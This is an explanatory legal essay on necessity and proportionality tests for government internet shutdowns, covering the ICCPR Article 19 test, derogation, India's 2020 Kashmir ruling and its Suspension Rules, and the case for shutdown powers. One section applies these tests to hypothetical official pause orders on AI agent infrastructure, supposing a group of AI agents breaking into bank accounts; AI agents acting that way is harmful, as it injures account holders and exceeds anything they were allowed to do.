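# Necessity and proportionality tests for ordering network shutdowns

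## Shutdown orders and the legal tests applied to them

A network shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet or phone service that an authority orders for an area, a population or a type of service. Governments order shutdowns during protests, elections, school exams and armed conflict, usually in the name of public safety and often without giving a reason. Courts and UN bodies have developed tests for deciding when such an order is lawful. They repeatedly face the problem that a shutdown affects everyone on the network, while any threat comes from only a few of them. The same problem would arise if a government ordered a halt to the shared computing services that AI agents run on.

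### How a shutdown happens

Usually, an official signs an order, telecom operators receive it, and their engineers stop the service. The operators have little room to refuse. Vodafone's *Managing shutdowns* explains that the company's operating licences oblige it to comply when local law requires it. A senior lawyer in the national subsidiary first checks whether the authority followed local law in issuing the demand and whether the company is legally bound to obey. The company then reads the demand as narrowly as it lawfully can, and asks officials to clarify or change one that looks too broad. This review is a real check, but a private one, and some governments can bypass it entirely because they have kept the technical means to cut access without the operator.

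In practice, governments often act less formally. *Internet shutdowns* (2022), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), describes governments that pressure companies outside any legal procedure, and companies that report threats against their staff and equipment. Licence terms and national laws may also forbid operators from telling customers what happened. This is a serious obstacle for courts, which would normally review the written order. In 138 of the shutdowns that civil society groups recorded between 2016 and 2021, nobody outside government could identify the authority responsible.

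Shutdowns differ considerably in form. A full blackout stops all internet service and sometimes phone service too. Afghanistan had one in 2025, while parts of the country were still recovering from an earthquake. Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* reports that it grounded flights, interrupted banking and cut off emergency communications. A blanket shutdown cuts all internet service for everyone in an area, whatever they use it for. The area may be a whole country or a single district.

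Some orders stop mobile data but leave fixed lines running. The government of the Indian state of Assam did this in Kokrajhar district, in a case that the Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* lists under January 2026. OHCHR points out that where most people go online by phone and only the well-off can afford broadband, this partial measure amounts to a complete blackout for the majority.

A government can also slow the service by limiting bandwidth or restricting phones to 2G, an early mobile standard barely adequate for a modern web page. The connection remains but is nearly useless, particularly for sharing video. According to Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising repression meets global resistance*, Togo's authorities slowed the internet from 9 am to midnight every day between 1 July and 5 September 2025, after protests against a new constitution. The authorities also blocked Facebook,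 Signal, Telegram, YouTube and the search engine DuckDuckGo, some for as long as three months.

Blocking a single platform is the narrowest common form of shutdown. Kenya's authorities blocked Telegram during the national secondary school exams in 2025, for the third year running.

Blocks on particular services can last much longer than nationwide shutdowns. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) covers incidents in 61 countries, and 70.8% of them lasted a day or less. Among nationwide shutdowns, 83.1% ended within a day, and the longest lasted 102 days. Many service blocks also end quickly, but those still in force had a median age of more than 900 days. A judge who considers only how much of the network an order cuts, and not for how long, will therefore miss much of the harm.

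Most long regional shutdowns have been tied to armed conflict or prolonged internal disputes. The shutdown in Ethiopia's Tigray region lasted about 819 days. The one in Jammu and Kashmir, which led to the Indian Supreme Court's 2020 ruling, exceeded 550 days, the longest on record in a democracy. Iran cut the internet nationwide on 8 January 2026. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre still listed that shutdown as ongoing in August, when it had lasted roughly twice as long as the previous record for a national shutdown.

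### How many, and for what stated reasons

The most cited shutdown figures come from Access Now, a digital rights organisation, and the #KeepItOn coalition of campaign groups it works with. Rosson and Anthonio report at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from the previous record of 304 in 2024 and from 289 in 2023. No comparable total exists yet for 2026, but Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* notes that 75 shutdowns in 33 countries were still running when the year began, compared with 54 in 26 countries a year earlier. According to Mishra (2026), UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, warned that several countries had already imposed blanket shutdowns that January.

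These totals depend heavily on what counts as one shutdown. Rosson and Anthonio found 11 exam-related shutdowns in 2025, while Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre found 59. Different counting methods probably explain much of the gap. Access Now counts each exam period once, reasoning that this roughly matches the number of times the authorities decided to cut the service. The six exam shutdowns it counts in Iraq contain 36 separate nationwide disruptions and another 16 confined to the Kurdistan region. The decision is arguably the better unit for a legal inquiry because somebody has to justify it, although the number of outages matters more to the people cut off.

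Emerging reports suggest that the Russian government imposed hundreds or even thousands of disruptions in 2025, across virtually every region, but Access Now had catalogued only 17 domestic ones when it published. Its total of 313 is therefore best read as a minimum, and small changes from year to year do not mean much.

Conflict was the leading trigger in 2025, with 125 shutdowns, followed by protests and political instability with 64. Elections accounted for 12. A trigger, however, is the setting in which a shutdown happens, and the reason a government gives can be something else. OHCHR drew on the coalition's records of 931 shutdowns between 2016 and 2021 to see what governments had actually offered as justification:

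| Official justification, 2016–2021 | Shutdowns |
|---|---|
| Public safety | 189 |
| National security | 150 |
| Hate speech, disinformation or other content deemed illegal or harmful | 132 |
| Unknown | 228 |

In nearly a quarter of cases, then, no one could test the reason for the shutdown because none was known. The situation had not obviously improved by 2025, when authorities publicly acknowledged only 33% of protest-related shutdowns. When they did, they mostly cited national security or public safety, even though most of these shutdowns coincided with anti-government or opposition protests. Russia gives a more specific reason, defence against drone attacks. Access Now disputes this, arguing that drones can fly without mobile internet and that many of the disruptions hit areas where no drones had attacked.

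### The three-part test

Much of the law on shutdowns starts from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that more than 170 states have joined. Article 19(2) protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds, and Article 19(3) allows states to restrict that freedom under certain conditions. *General comment No. 34* sets out how to read those conditions. The UN Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the treaty, adopted it in July 2011, months after Egypt's government had cut the internet during mass protests. The Committee's general comments are not binding in themselves, but courts give them a lot of weight.

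To pass the three-part test, a restriction must be provided by law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate.

The first part of the test, legality, requires a clear, accessible law that gives the authority issuing the order the power to make it. The Committee requires that the law be precise enough for people to regulate their conduct by it and that it not give officials unfettered discretion. According to OHCHR, a shutdown statute that refers only to public order or national security, without specifying the circumstances and conditions in which officials may cut the network, is probably too vague.

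A state may restrict expression only to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. Most shutdown orders can formally meet this requirement, since an official can nearly always invoke public order. Exam shutdowns are harder to justify because preventing cheating is not a listed aim, so a government would have to argue that cheating threatens public order or the rights of honest candidates. The Committee also rules out any use of Article 19(3) to suppress advocacy of multi-party democracy or human rights, which bears on shutdowns during opposition rallies.

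Most of the argument is over the third part of the test. The state bears the burden of proof and must demonstrate, "in specific and individualized fashion", what the threat is and why this particular action is necessary and proportionate, including a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. A government can do that for a single post that calls for an attack, but it is much harder for an order that cuts off a whole district, because nearly all the expression it stops has no connection with the threat. The Committee adds that restrictions on websites and internet services should generally target specific content, and that generic bans on particular sites and systems are incompatible with Article 19(3). OHCHR goes further and concludes that blanket shutdowns can never be justified. The UN Human Rights Council has condemned shutdowns in resolutions since 2016, though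 governments continue to order them.

### The four stages of proportionality

Courts in many countries assess proportionality by asking four questions in order. These questions would apply if, for example, officials suspended all mobile data in a district for a week after rumours on a messaging app set off mob attacks there.

1. Does the measure pursue a legitimate goal? Preventing mob attacks qualifies, and sparing a minister embarrassment does not.
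2. Is it a suitable means to that goal? The suspension passes if the rumours travel mainly by phone, and fails if they spread just as fast by word of mouth.
3. Would a less restrictive measure have served? If blocking the one app or sending more police would have stopped the attacks, the wider cut fails.
4. Is there a fair balance between benefit and harm? Even if nothing milder would work, a week without mobile payments or online medical advice for a million people may be too high a price for preventing a few broken windows.

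An order that fails at any stage is disproportionate. The first question largely repeats the second part of the three-part test, so only the other three add to it. The Committee covers those three briefly in its comment: a restriction must be appropriate to its protective function, be the least intrusive instrument that might achieve it, and be proportionate to the interest it protects. National courts word the stages in their own ways, as the Indian Supreme Court did in the Kashmir case.

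In the treaty, "necessary" can refer to the whole inquiry into whether a restriction goes too far. But courts that work through the four stages usually use "necessity" only for the third, the search for the least restrictive measure. This narrower sense is more useful for comparing shutdown cases.

Exam shutdowns suggest that the second stage, suitability, is more than a formality. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre point out that candidates have cheated with hidden earpieces over ordinary phone calls, and that Bluetooth and local Wi-Fi links can keep working when the internet is down. A shutdown may still pass this stage, because a measure can be suitable without being perfect, and closing one channel may reduce cheating. But these workarounds weaken the government's case at the fourth stage, where the doubtful benefit must outweigh the certain harm to everyone else who needed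 the network.

### Derogation in an emergency

The discussion so far concerns ordinary restrictions, where the right remains fully in force and the state must justify each limit on it. Article 4 of the Covenant also allows a more drastic measure, derogation, by which a state temporarily suspends some of its treaty obligations.

A state may derogate only during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation and that it has officially proclaimed. It must tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has derogated from and why, and notify them again when the derogation ends. The measures may go only as far as the situation strictly requires. They may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, or conflict with the state's other duties under international law. The treaty allows no derogation from some rights, including the right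 to life and the prohibition of torture, but it does allow derogation from freedom of expression. The treaty does not list freedom of opinion as exempt from derogation, but the Committee treats it as exempt, reasoning that no emergency could make suspending it necessary.

A government that derogates must still act proportionately. Article 4 allows only measures that are "strictly required", and in a 2001 comment on emergencies the Committee applied that test to the duration, geographical coverage and scope of a state's measures. A nationwide shutdown in response to fighting in one province would be hard to defend under either Article 4 or Article 19(3). A government that calls a riot an emergency at a press conference, but neither formally proclaims one nor notifies anybody, cannot rely on Article 4, so its shutdown order must meet the ordinary test in Article 19(3).

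### AI agents and the pause order

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software. An agent asked to organise a conference may search for venues, write to several of them, compare the replies and pay a deposit. Agents depend on shared services, called agent infrastructure, which comprise access to the underlying model, computing power, gateways to outside tools, identity systems, messaging and payments. A pause order is a binding instruction by a public authority to suspend some or all of that infrastructure temporarily. Shutdown cases are a natural comparison because both kinds of order stop a shared service to reach a few of its users. An authority might respond to one group of agents breaking into bank accounts by ordering a model provider to stop serving every agent in the country, much as a district official might respond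 to one group of rioters by cutting off everyone's phone service.

In both settings the order has a collateral effect, meaning harm to people and services that had nothing to do with the threat. OHCHR treats this as inherent in shutdowns, which "inevitably affect many users with legitimate pursuits". The types of order are also fairly similar. An authority could halt all model access in a region, limit how many actions agents may take in an hour, close a single tool gateway, or suspend only the accounts under suspicion. Those options differ in severity in the same way as a full blackout, a slowed connection and a block on one app, so at the third stage of proportionality the authority would likewise have to explain why a narrower order would not have been enough.

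## The Indian Supreme Court's Kashmir ruling of 2020

The Supreme Court of India first considered an internet shutdown in depth after the authorities cut off internet access in Kashmir in August 2019. Justice Ramana delivered the three-judge bench's judgment in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* on 10 January 2020, more than five months into the blackout. He set a demanding test for shutdown orders but did not order the government to restore any service.

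### The blackout and the missing orders

In early August 2019 the government of Jammu and Kashmir, then a state of India, advised tourists and pilgrims to cut short their visits. Officials then told schools and offices to close. On 4 August mobile networks, internet service and landlines stopped working in the Kashmir valley. The next day the President of India ended the region's special constitutional status by order. That same day, district magistrates restricted movement and public gatherings under Section 144 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a general power to issue urgent orders against an anticipated danger.

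Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 August. Her newspaper could not distribute its Srinagar edition on 5 August and, by her account, could not publish it from 6 August until 11 October. She asked the court to quash the shutdown orders and restore all communications. Ghulam Nabi Azad, a former chief minister of the state, filed a second petition.

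The government's case rested on decades of insurgency. According to the state's figures, 71,038 terrorist incidents between 1990 and 2019 had killed 14,038 civilians and 5,292 members of the security forces. The Solicitor General argued that messages from outside the country could set off violence and that officials could not separate troublemakers from ordinary citizens. He also said that the authorities had never restricted the internet in Jammu and Ladakh, the state's other two regions. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta, who were lawyers for one of the parties, dispute this in *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*. They cite the government's own affidavit of September 2019 as evidence that those regions had also lost internet service and had kept only their landlines. Ramana wrote in his opening paragraph that the two sides' accounts were "factually irreconcilable", and he did not try to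 reconcile them.

The petitioners also had to challenge orders they had not seen. In October 2019 the Solicitor General claimed privilege over the orders. He later dropped the claim and produced samples, saying it was difficult to produce every order because officials were withdrawing and changing them daily. The court eventually received eight orders on communications. Inspectors General of Police had signed four, each for his own zone, and the state's Principal Secretary for home affairs had signed the other four, which confirmed the police orders.

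In paragraphs 15 to 18 Ramana held that difficulty in collecting the orders did not excuse the state from producing them. When someone challenges a restriction on fundamental rights, the state should place all the relevant orders before the court. To withhold any of them, it must claim a specific privilege or public interest on affidavit, and the judges then decide whether that claim outweighs the petitioner's interest. They may allow the state to black out part of an order. This part of the ruling is clear and useful, but the court set no penalty for breaching it, and the missing orders later became one of its reasons for granting the petitioners so little.

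### Rights online and total bans

The Indian constitution protects freedom of speech in Article 19(1)(a) and the freedom to carry on a trade or profession in Article 19(1)(g). Ramana held in paragraphs 26 to 28 that both protections apply to activity over the internet. For speech, he relied on earlier decisions that had protected expression in print, in films on state television and over the airwaves. The Solicitor General had argued that the law on newspapers could not apply to the internet, because people can easily reply and spread messages online. The court answered in paragraph 25 that a medium's wider reach is no reason to deny the right.

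Any restriction on online speech must therefore satisfy Article 19(2), which allows "reasonable restrictions" for a fixed list of purposes, including the security of the state, public order and preventing incitement to an offence. Article 19(6) similarly allows reasonable restrictions on trade. The trade holding matters because a shutdown stops shops from taking payments and firms from reaching customers, even when no one involved wants to express an opinion.

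In paragraphs 32 and 33 the court rejected the petitioners' argument that a restriction can never amount to a complete ban, holding that a restriction may include complete prohibition in appropriate cases. The ban must not burden speech excessively, and the government must justify it and explain why lesser alternatives would be inadequate. Whether a measure is a complete ban is a question of fact that judges decide in each case.

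Indian law has no absolute rule against a blanket shutdown. Several of the precedents Ramana cited for this concerned businesses, including a cotton association and a saw mill. Shutting down a network stops millions of unrelated activities, whereas closing a saw mill stops only one kind, so Ramana should have argued more fully for applying these precedents to networks. The limit on the power to order a shutdown is the duty to explain why milder measures would fail, and most of the judgment's theory is about how strict that duty should be.

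### Three versions of necessity

Paragraphs 56 to 66 compare three versions of necessity, the third stage of proportionality.

In the German version of the test, the Federal Constitutional Court asks whether an equally effective but milder alternative existed. A milder measure will usually be at least slightly less effective, so the government tends to pass this stage, and the court decides the case at the final stage by weighing benefit against harm. Canada's version comes from its Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *R. v. Oakes*. The government's goal must be important enough to justify overriding a right, and its measures must impair that right "as little as possible". As Ramana read it, a milder alternative here does not have to work equally well. This places a heavy burden on the government, because someone can nearly always think of a slightly milder policy.

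The legal scholar David Bilchitz objected to both results. Under the German test, he argued, almost every policy counts as necessary, while a strict reading of the Canadian one would strike down well-meant policies and lead judges to substitute their own views for the legislature's. He proposed a middle version with four steps:

1. Identify all the feasible alternatives, and be explicit about what makes an alternative feasible.
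2. Work out how far each would achieve the government's goal, and keep only those that would do so in a real and substantial way.
3. Compare how the government's measure and the remaining alternatives would affect fundamental rights, accepting that the estimates will be approximate.
4. Decide whether the government's measure is the best of them overall, given both how well it achieves the goal and how much it burdens rights.

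A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a full shutdown would stop 90% of the messages calling for violence in a district, and blocking a few messaging apps would stop 80%.

| Version | Does the app block count as an alternative? | Result for the full shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| German | No, because it is less effective | Passes this stage and goes on to the final balance |
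| *Oakes*, as the court read it | Yes, because it is milder | Fails |
| Bilchitz | Yes, because it achieves most of the goal | Depends on whether the last 10 points are worth cutting off hospitals, banks and everyone else |

Bilchitz's version seems the best suited to shutdowns. Under it, a government cannot justify a total cut merely by showing that it is the most effective option, which it often will be, and officials do not have to accept a milder measure that barely works. But applying it requires evidence about the alternatives, and in the Kashmir case the state had supplied very little.

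India had already moved towards this position in an earlier judgment on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme. Justice Sikri kept the four German stages, including the words "equally effective", but said that courts should apply them with a focus on Bilchitz's steps. He called the result an amalgam of the German and Canadian approaches. Ramana quoted this passage with approval and added in paragraph 65 that fundamental rights need a "sensible necessity test" that makes them neither absolute nor too weak.

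### The court's own test

The court set out its own requirements in paragraphs 70 to 72, after surveying the theory. Officials must apply them before making any order that restricts fundamental rights, and judges must apply them afterwards. An authority must identify its goal, which must be legitimate. It must then assess whether an alternative would further the same goal, and it may use only the least restrictive measure in the circumstances. It must also have enough material to support the order, which must remain open to judicial review.

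Ramana also required the restriction to fit the emergency in area and time. Officials must consider the restriction's area, duration and type, how urgent the situation is, and what stage the emergency has reached. An order that was proportionate on the first night of a riot may therefore stop being proportionate a week later. In his discussion of the magistrates' orders, at paragraph 133, he added that the threshold rises when an authority wants to impose restrictions over a larger area or for a longer time.

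This summary is looser than the discussion before it. It has no separate suitability stage, although the court had just set one out in its account of the earlier cases. Balancing appears only in general remarks about giving each factor its proper weight. Most seriously, the court required the least restrictive measure without saying how effective an alternative must be to count, which is the question on which the German, Canadian and Bilchitz versions differ. A government lawyer can therefore quote "equally effective" from the Aadhaar judgment, and a petitioner can reply that paragraph 70 omits those words.

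The judges applied the test most directly to the state's claim that it lacked the technology to open some parts of the internet while closing others. Ramana wrote in paragraph 75 that accepting this claim would give the government "a free pass to put a complete internet blockage every time". The Solicitor General had told the judges that officials could not block social media alone. The court responded in paragraph 102 that the state should at least have tried to find out whether this was feasible.

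The court rejected lack of technology as a standing excuse for a full shutdown. This rightly puts the burden on the government, since only it and the operators know what the network can do. But the court did not find that a selective block would have worked in Kashmir, and the evidence was mixed. Azad's counsel cited orders from Bihar, and from Jammu and Kashmir itself in 2017, that had restricted only social media. The Solicitor General replied that the 2017 attempt had failed.

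On 14 January 2020, four days after the ruling, the government of Jammu and Kashmir allowed mobile access to a list of approved websites at 2G speed, as Mukhopadhyay and Gupta report. It still banned social media and virtual private networks, which people use to get around blocks. This weakened the state's position by showing that selective access was possible in some form. It does not prove that blocking social media alone would have kept determined users out in August, since allowing only a short list of sites is different from blocking a few and leaving the rest of the internet open.

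The Solicitor General had more success with his other argument, that officials could not tell troublemakers from everyone else. It concerned the magistrates' orders restricting movement, which Azad's counsel argued must be aimed at the people expected to disturb the peace. In paragraph 124, Ramana rejected counsel's argument, relying on an earlier seven-judge decision. A magistrate may issue a general order when the number of people is so large that distinguishing them from the public would be risky, although anyone affected may challenge an order that is too general. Ramana also quoted a 1981 decision that treats a total suspension of rights as a last resort for an "extremely extraordinary situation". The court did not explain how these precedents on crowds apply to a telephone network, where an operator can often identify an individual subscriber.

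### The 2017 Suspension Rules

Before 2017, magistrates shut down the internet under Section 144 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a general power they also used against gatherings. The High Court of Gujarat upheld one such order in 2015. In 2017 the central government issued the Suspension Rules under the Telegraph Act of 1885 to set a specific procedure for shutdowns. New rules replaced them in 2024. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act allows the government to block particular websites, but the Supreme Court said in paragraph 81 of its 2020 ruling that officials cannot use it to restrict the internet generally.

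Ramana set out the procedure in paragraphs 84 to 88. The last row of the table is the court's own addition.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension order, with written reasons | The home secretary of the central or state government | None |
| Emergency order in "unavoidable circumstances" | An officer of at least joint secretary rank whom the home secretary has authorised | None |
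| Confirmation of the emergency order | The home secretary | 24 hours, or the order lapses |
| Copy of the order to the Review Committee | The home secretary | Next working day |
| First review | The Review Committee | Five working days after the order |
| Further reviews | The Review Committee | Seven working days after the previous review |

The Review Committee has three senior officials. For central government orders, they are the Cabinet Secretary and the secretaries for legal affairs and telecommunications. For state orders, they are the Chief Secretary, the law secretary and one other secretary, who cannot be the home secretary. This prevents the official who signed the order from reviewing it, but all three members still work for the government that imposed the shutdown.

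The court interpreted these steps strictly. An officer who signs an order in an emergency must give reasons, just as the home secretary must, explaining both why the measure was necessary and what the unavoidable circumstance was. Ramana said the purpose was to build the proportionality analysis into the Rules, so that officials must carry it out when drafting the order instead of leaving lawyers to reconstruct it later. When confirming the order, the home secretary must consider it independently and take account of anything that has changed since the officer signed it.

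An order must also meet two conditions in Section 5(2) of the Telegraph Act. First, there must be a public emergency, or the order must be in the interest of public safety. Second, the authority must be satisfied that the order is "necessary or expedient" for a purpose such as public order or the security of the state. "Expedient" alone is a weak standard, since a shutdown may be expedient merely because it is convenient for the police. In paragraph 94, the court addressed this by also requiring officials to satisfy proportionality.

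The court said less about the first condition. According to paragraph 93, a public emergency must be serious, and judges will decide case by case whether one exists. Malik (2022), in *The Legality of Internet Shutdown in India*, criticises the court for not defining public order or public safety more clearly. She points to later shutdowns in Rajasthan and West Bengal to stop cheating in exams, which in her view concern neither. Her objection is strong, because a firm definition could have ruled out all such orders without judges having to weigh evidence about each one.

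Mukhopadhyay and Gupta instead criticize paragraph 93 because the court compared a public emergency under the Telegraph Act with one that permits derogation under Article 4 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, even though India had not made the official proclamation that derogation requires. The comparison can still help show how grave an emergency must be.

### What the court added

The Rules did not require the government to publish its orders. In paragraph 96 Ramana read this requirement into the Rules, on the principle that an order affecting people's lives, liberty or property must be available to them whether or not the statute says so. Anyone affected by a shutdown may challenge it in a High Court, and publication helps them do so because it is hard to argue that an order's reasons are inadequate without having read them.

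The Rules also set no maximum length for a suspension, although their title described suspensions as "temporary". The court held in paragraph 100 that an indefinite suspension is impermissible, and it ordered the Review Committee to review each continuing suspension within seven working days of its previous review. The Rules had required the committee to check only whether an order complied with Section 5(2), but the court required it to check also whether the order was still proportionate.

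Periodic review is weaker than a maximum duration. If the home secretary signs an order on a Monday, and the working week runs from Monday to Friday, the first review is due by the following Monday and the second by the Wednesday of the week after. A weekend shutdown would end before the committee had to meet. A long shutdown could lawfully continue for as long as the committee kept approving it and each approval was justified. The court presented the arrangement as a temporary measure until the legislature dealt with the problem.

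The court gives its formal directions in paragraph 152. Some set rules for the future, and others cover what the government must do about Kashmir. Most of the rules repeat the reasoning already described, that suspensions must be temporary and proportionate and that courts may review them. The court adds that magistrates may not use their power under Section 144 to suppress legitimate opinion or the exercise of democratic rights, and that issuing repeated orders would be an abuse of that power.

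For Kashmir itself, Ramana directed the authorities to publish all orders in force, review the suspensions "forthwith" and revoke any that did not comply with the law as he had stated it. Where the internet was unlikely to return soon, they were to consider immediately allowing government websites, limited online banking, hospital services and other essential services. Because they only had to consider this, the judgment did not entitle even a hospital to a connection.

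### Principle without relief

The court did not decide whether the Kashmir shutdown was lawful, although that was one of the questions it had listed. It did not quash any orders or restore any services. It also did not rule on the validity of the Suspension Rules, because neither side had argued the point (paragraph 84). Mukhopadhyay and Gupta explain that the petitioners deliberately left it out because they wanted to challenge how officials had used the power before challenging the power itself.

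The court explained in paragraph 102 why it did not go further. The Solicitor General had said the authorities were relaxing the restrictions and had already lifted some. He had also said a danger to public safety remained, and Ramana thought the judges could not ignore this when the state had not fully informed them about local conditions. The court did not have all the orders before it, and it was unclear which were still in force. The judges therefore left the authorities to make fresh decisions under the new guidelines.

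This argument has some merit. Judges who do not know which orders are in force cannot easily quash them, and a mistaken order to reconnect a region with an active insurgency might lead to deaths. But the court did not know because the government had not told it, and the court had already rejected the government's excuse in paragraph 18. The government therefore benefited from withholding the orders. The judges could have set a deadline for producing the remaining orders, or ruled on the eight they had.

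Mukhopadhyay and Gupta make this criticism at length. They argue that the court endorsed a rigorous, evidence-based standard but did not apply it, which left 12.5 million people without any immediate remedy. Their role in the litigation gives them an interest in the argument, but most of it can be checked against the judgment. The best example is the petitioners' objection to the signatures, which was that an Inspector General of Police did not qualify as an authorised officer under the Rules and could not be made one. The court could have settled this by reading the Rules, without second-guessing any security assessment, but it gave no answer.

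The question mattered because Ramana, quoting a 1975 decision, held in paragraph 98 that an authority required by law to use a power in a certain way must use it that way or not at all. If the police officers had no power to sign, their four orders were arguably void from the start. The government might have replied that the Principal Secretary's confirmation cured the defect, since he could have issued the orders himself. A ruling either way would have given officials elsewhere in India a clear rule about who may sign.

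The judges did not test the security evidence either. Late in the hearings the Solicitor General offered confidential documents that he did not want the petitioners to see. Azad's counsel said that the court could assume such intelligence existed. Ramana accepted this in paragraph 135 and did not examine whether the material was adequate. The concession spared the petitioners a secret hearing, but it also meant that nobody made the comparison between threat and measure that proportionality requires.

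In paragraph 130, the court warned against "excessive utility of the proportionality doctrine" in matters of national security, sovereignty and integrity. This warning may do more lasting damage. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta point out that the court neither justified this exception nor said what standard should apply instead. They add that the constitution already allows the government to suspend the enforcement of certain rights in a crisis by formally declaring an emergency, which exposes it to parliamentary scrutiny and political consequences. Relaxing the test without a declaration lets a government avoid both. The warning is brief and comes in the discussion of magistrates' orders, so a later court could reasonably confine it to that context. But governments cite national security for many shutdowns, and their lawyers are likely to quote the warning.

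Bhasin's claim about press freedom failed for lack of evidence. She argued that the combined restrictions had a chilling effect on journalism. In paragraph 151 Ramana suggested comparing her position with that of similar people, and noted that she had not shown that other publishers in the area were unable to print. The Solicitor General said that other newspapers had continued to appear. Since she had by then resumed publication, the court said only that governments must respect press freedom at all times. The result is awkward because a communications blackout makes such evidence unusually hard to collect.

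The Gauhati High Court had recently been bolder than the Supreme Court. In December 2019 the government of Assam suspended mobile and broadband services during protests over a citizenship law. According to Malik, the court criticised the state for keeping mobile internet off after normality had returned, and ordered it to restore service immediately. The situation in Assam was easier to judge than Kashmir's insurgency, which had a cross-border element, but the case shows that Indian judges could order a reconnection when they found that the reason for a shutdown no longer applied.

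Malik views the Kashmir ruling as a whole more favorably. She concludes that the court closed procedural loopholes in the Rules and gave people a framework for challenging later shutdowns. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta concede that the publication requirement allowed a journalists' group to put specific orders before the Supreme Court later in 2020, when the group challenged the continuing 2G limit on mobile internet. They and Malik disagree mainly about how much a good test helps people who are still offline after the court has announced it.

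### Internet access as a right

The court also protected speech and trade carried on over the internet but left open whether people have a right to internet access itself. In paragraph 28, Ramana noted that no lawyer had asked for a declaration on that right. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta treat the ruling as recognising a derivative right to access, because people need access to exercise other rights. Malik thinks the court missed the opportunity to recognise a right to access, and mentions that the High Court of Kerala had already recognised it as part of the rights to education and privacy. Her reading is closer to the wording of paragraph 28.

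The Supreme Court answered the question on 15 October 2026. According to Yadav's *Children too have fundamental right to access internet*, Justices Pardiwala and Vinod Chandran held that access to and use of the internet is a fundamental right of every individual. They based the right on Article 21, which protects life and personal liberty, read together with the speech guarantee in Article 19(1)(a).

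The October order was mainly about finding and removing child sexual abuse material, not about a shutdown. Fathima and Chandrashekar (2026) report that the court told the central government to strengthen the mechanisms for doing so. In an earlier order in the same proceedings, *Just Rights For Children Alliance & Another Versus S. Harish & Others* (2026), the Supreme Court of India had taken up a complaint that social media companies were failing to report such material to the Indian police. Internet access came up because one way to protect children is to keep them offline. Hindustan Times' *Children have a fundamental right to internet access, blanket bans disproportionate* (2026) places the court's remarks in the context of growing calls for minimum ages on social media.

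The judges' reasoning nevertheless bears on shutdowns. They said that protective measures must target the harmful material and those responsible for it, including platforms that fail to remove it. Keeping children offline because of those failures would, in a phrase Yadav quotes, "mistake the victim for the problem". People in a district that loses its internet because a few residents are planning violence could make the same argument. The new right has limits, since the court still allowed proportionate safeguards such as parental oversight and a special mode for children's accounts.

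After the two-judge bench's ruling, a petitioner challenging a shutdown no longer needs to show that the order interfered with speech or a trade, which should help someone who used the connection to see a doctor or attend a class. The government must still be allowed to justify the restriction, and the obvious starting point remains the 2020 test, which does not specify how effective an alternative must be. A government might also argue that the two-judge bench's statement does not settle the law on shutdowns because the case was about child protection. That argument looks fairly weak, because the judges stated the right in general terms and the larger bench in 2020 had deliberately left the question open.

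It is less clear whether the right obliges the state to provide a connection to people who have none. In 2020 Ramana described all the fundamental rights in the constitution except education as limits on what the state may do. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta disputed this, citing decisions that required the state to provide food and health care. A shutdown case does not depend on the answer, because the network already exists and the petitioner is only asking the government to stop blocking it.

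## The case for allowing shutdowns under safeguards

Governments and courts that accept shutdowns argue that officials must be able to cut a network quickly when violence threatens, provided that a written law specifies who may do it, on what grounds and for how long. In October 2026, for example, India's central government told the Supreme Court that suspending mobile data around a Delhi protest had been necessary and proportionate, and asked the judges to permit suspensions that comply with the statutory safeguards, according to IANS's *Govt defends Oct 10 Delhi internet shutdown before SC* (2026).

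### Why officials want the power

The first argument for allowing shutdowns is that officials may have to act quickly. A false report of a killing can reach thousands of phones within an hour, and a crowd can gather before the police find out where the report came from. An official who waits for proof that violence is coming may not get it until people are dying. In the Kashmir case, the Supreme Court of India recorded the Attorney General's view that, given the region's cross-border terrorism and internal militancy, it would have been foolish not to take preventive measures.

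Officials also tend to know more than judges. They have police reports from the street and intelligence that they cannot safely publish, and the public will blame them if they guess wrong. A judge usually sees only a selection of papers, weeks later. Defenders of the power add that an unnecessary shutdown is a less serious mistake than failing to prevent a deadly riot, because internet access can be restored but the deaths are irreversible. This argument depends on shutdowns reducing violence, which needs its own evidence. It is also weakened by the fact that a shutdown can itself kill, for example when a family cannot call an ambulance.

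Governments without a written shutdown power have often cut networks anyway, through informal pressure on operators or under a general police power. A shutdown statute at least requires a signed order with a reason and an expiry date, which a petitioner can challenge. This seems to be the best argument for allowing shutdowns, and it depends on the safeguards working rather than on trust in officials.

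### The Gujarat ruling of 2015

In August 2015 the Patidar community's campaign for quotas in the Indian state of Gujarat turned violent. Hardik Patel, one of the campaign's leaders, had reportedly used WhatsApp to call a statewide strike, according to the Centre for Internet & Society. The police cited rumours and the gathering of crowds through WhatsApp as reasons to ban mobile internet. The ban ran from 25 to 31 August in most of Gujarat and lasted longer in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat.

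A law student, Gaurav Vyas, asked the Gujarat High Court to declare the ban unconstitutional. Two judges dismissed his petition on 15 September in *Gaurav Sureshbhai Vyas v. State of Gujarat* (2015). Vyas argued first that the authorities should have used Section 69A of the Information Technology Act instead of the general power in Section 144 of the Code of Criminal Procedure. The judges replied that officials may use Section 69A to block particular websites, while Section 144 lets them give directions to the companies that provide internet access.

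The judges then said they would ask whether officials had acted arbitrarily or without any material, but not whether the material was sufficient. Rioting had broken out in several places and the state had produced relevant material, so they upheld the ban.

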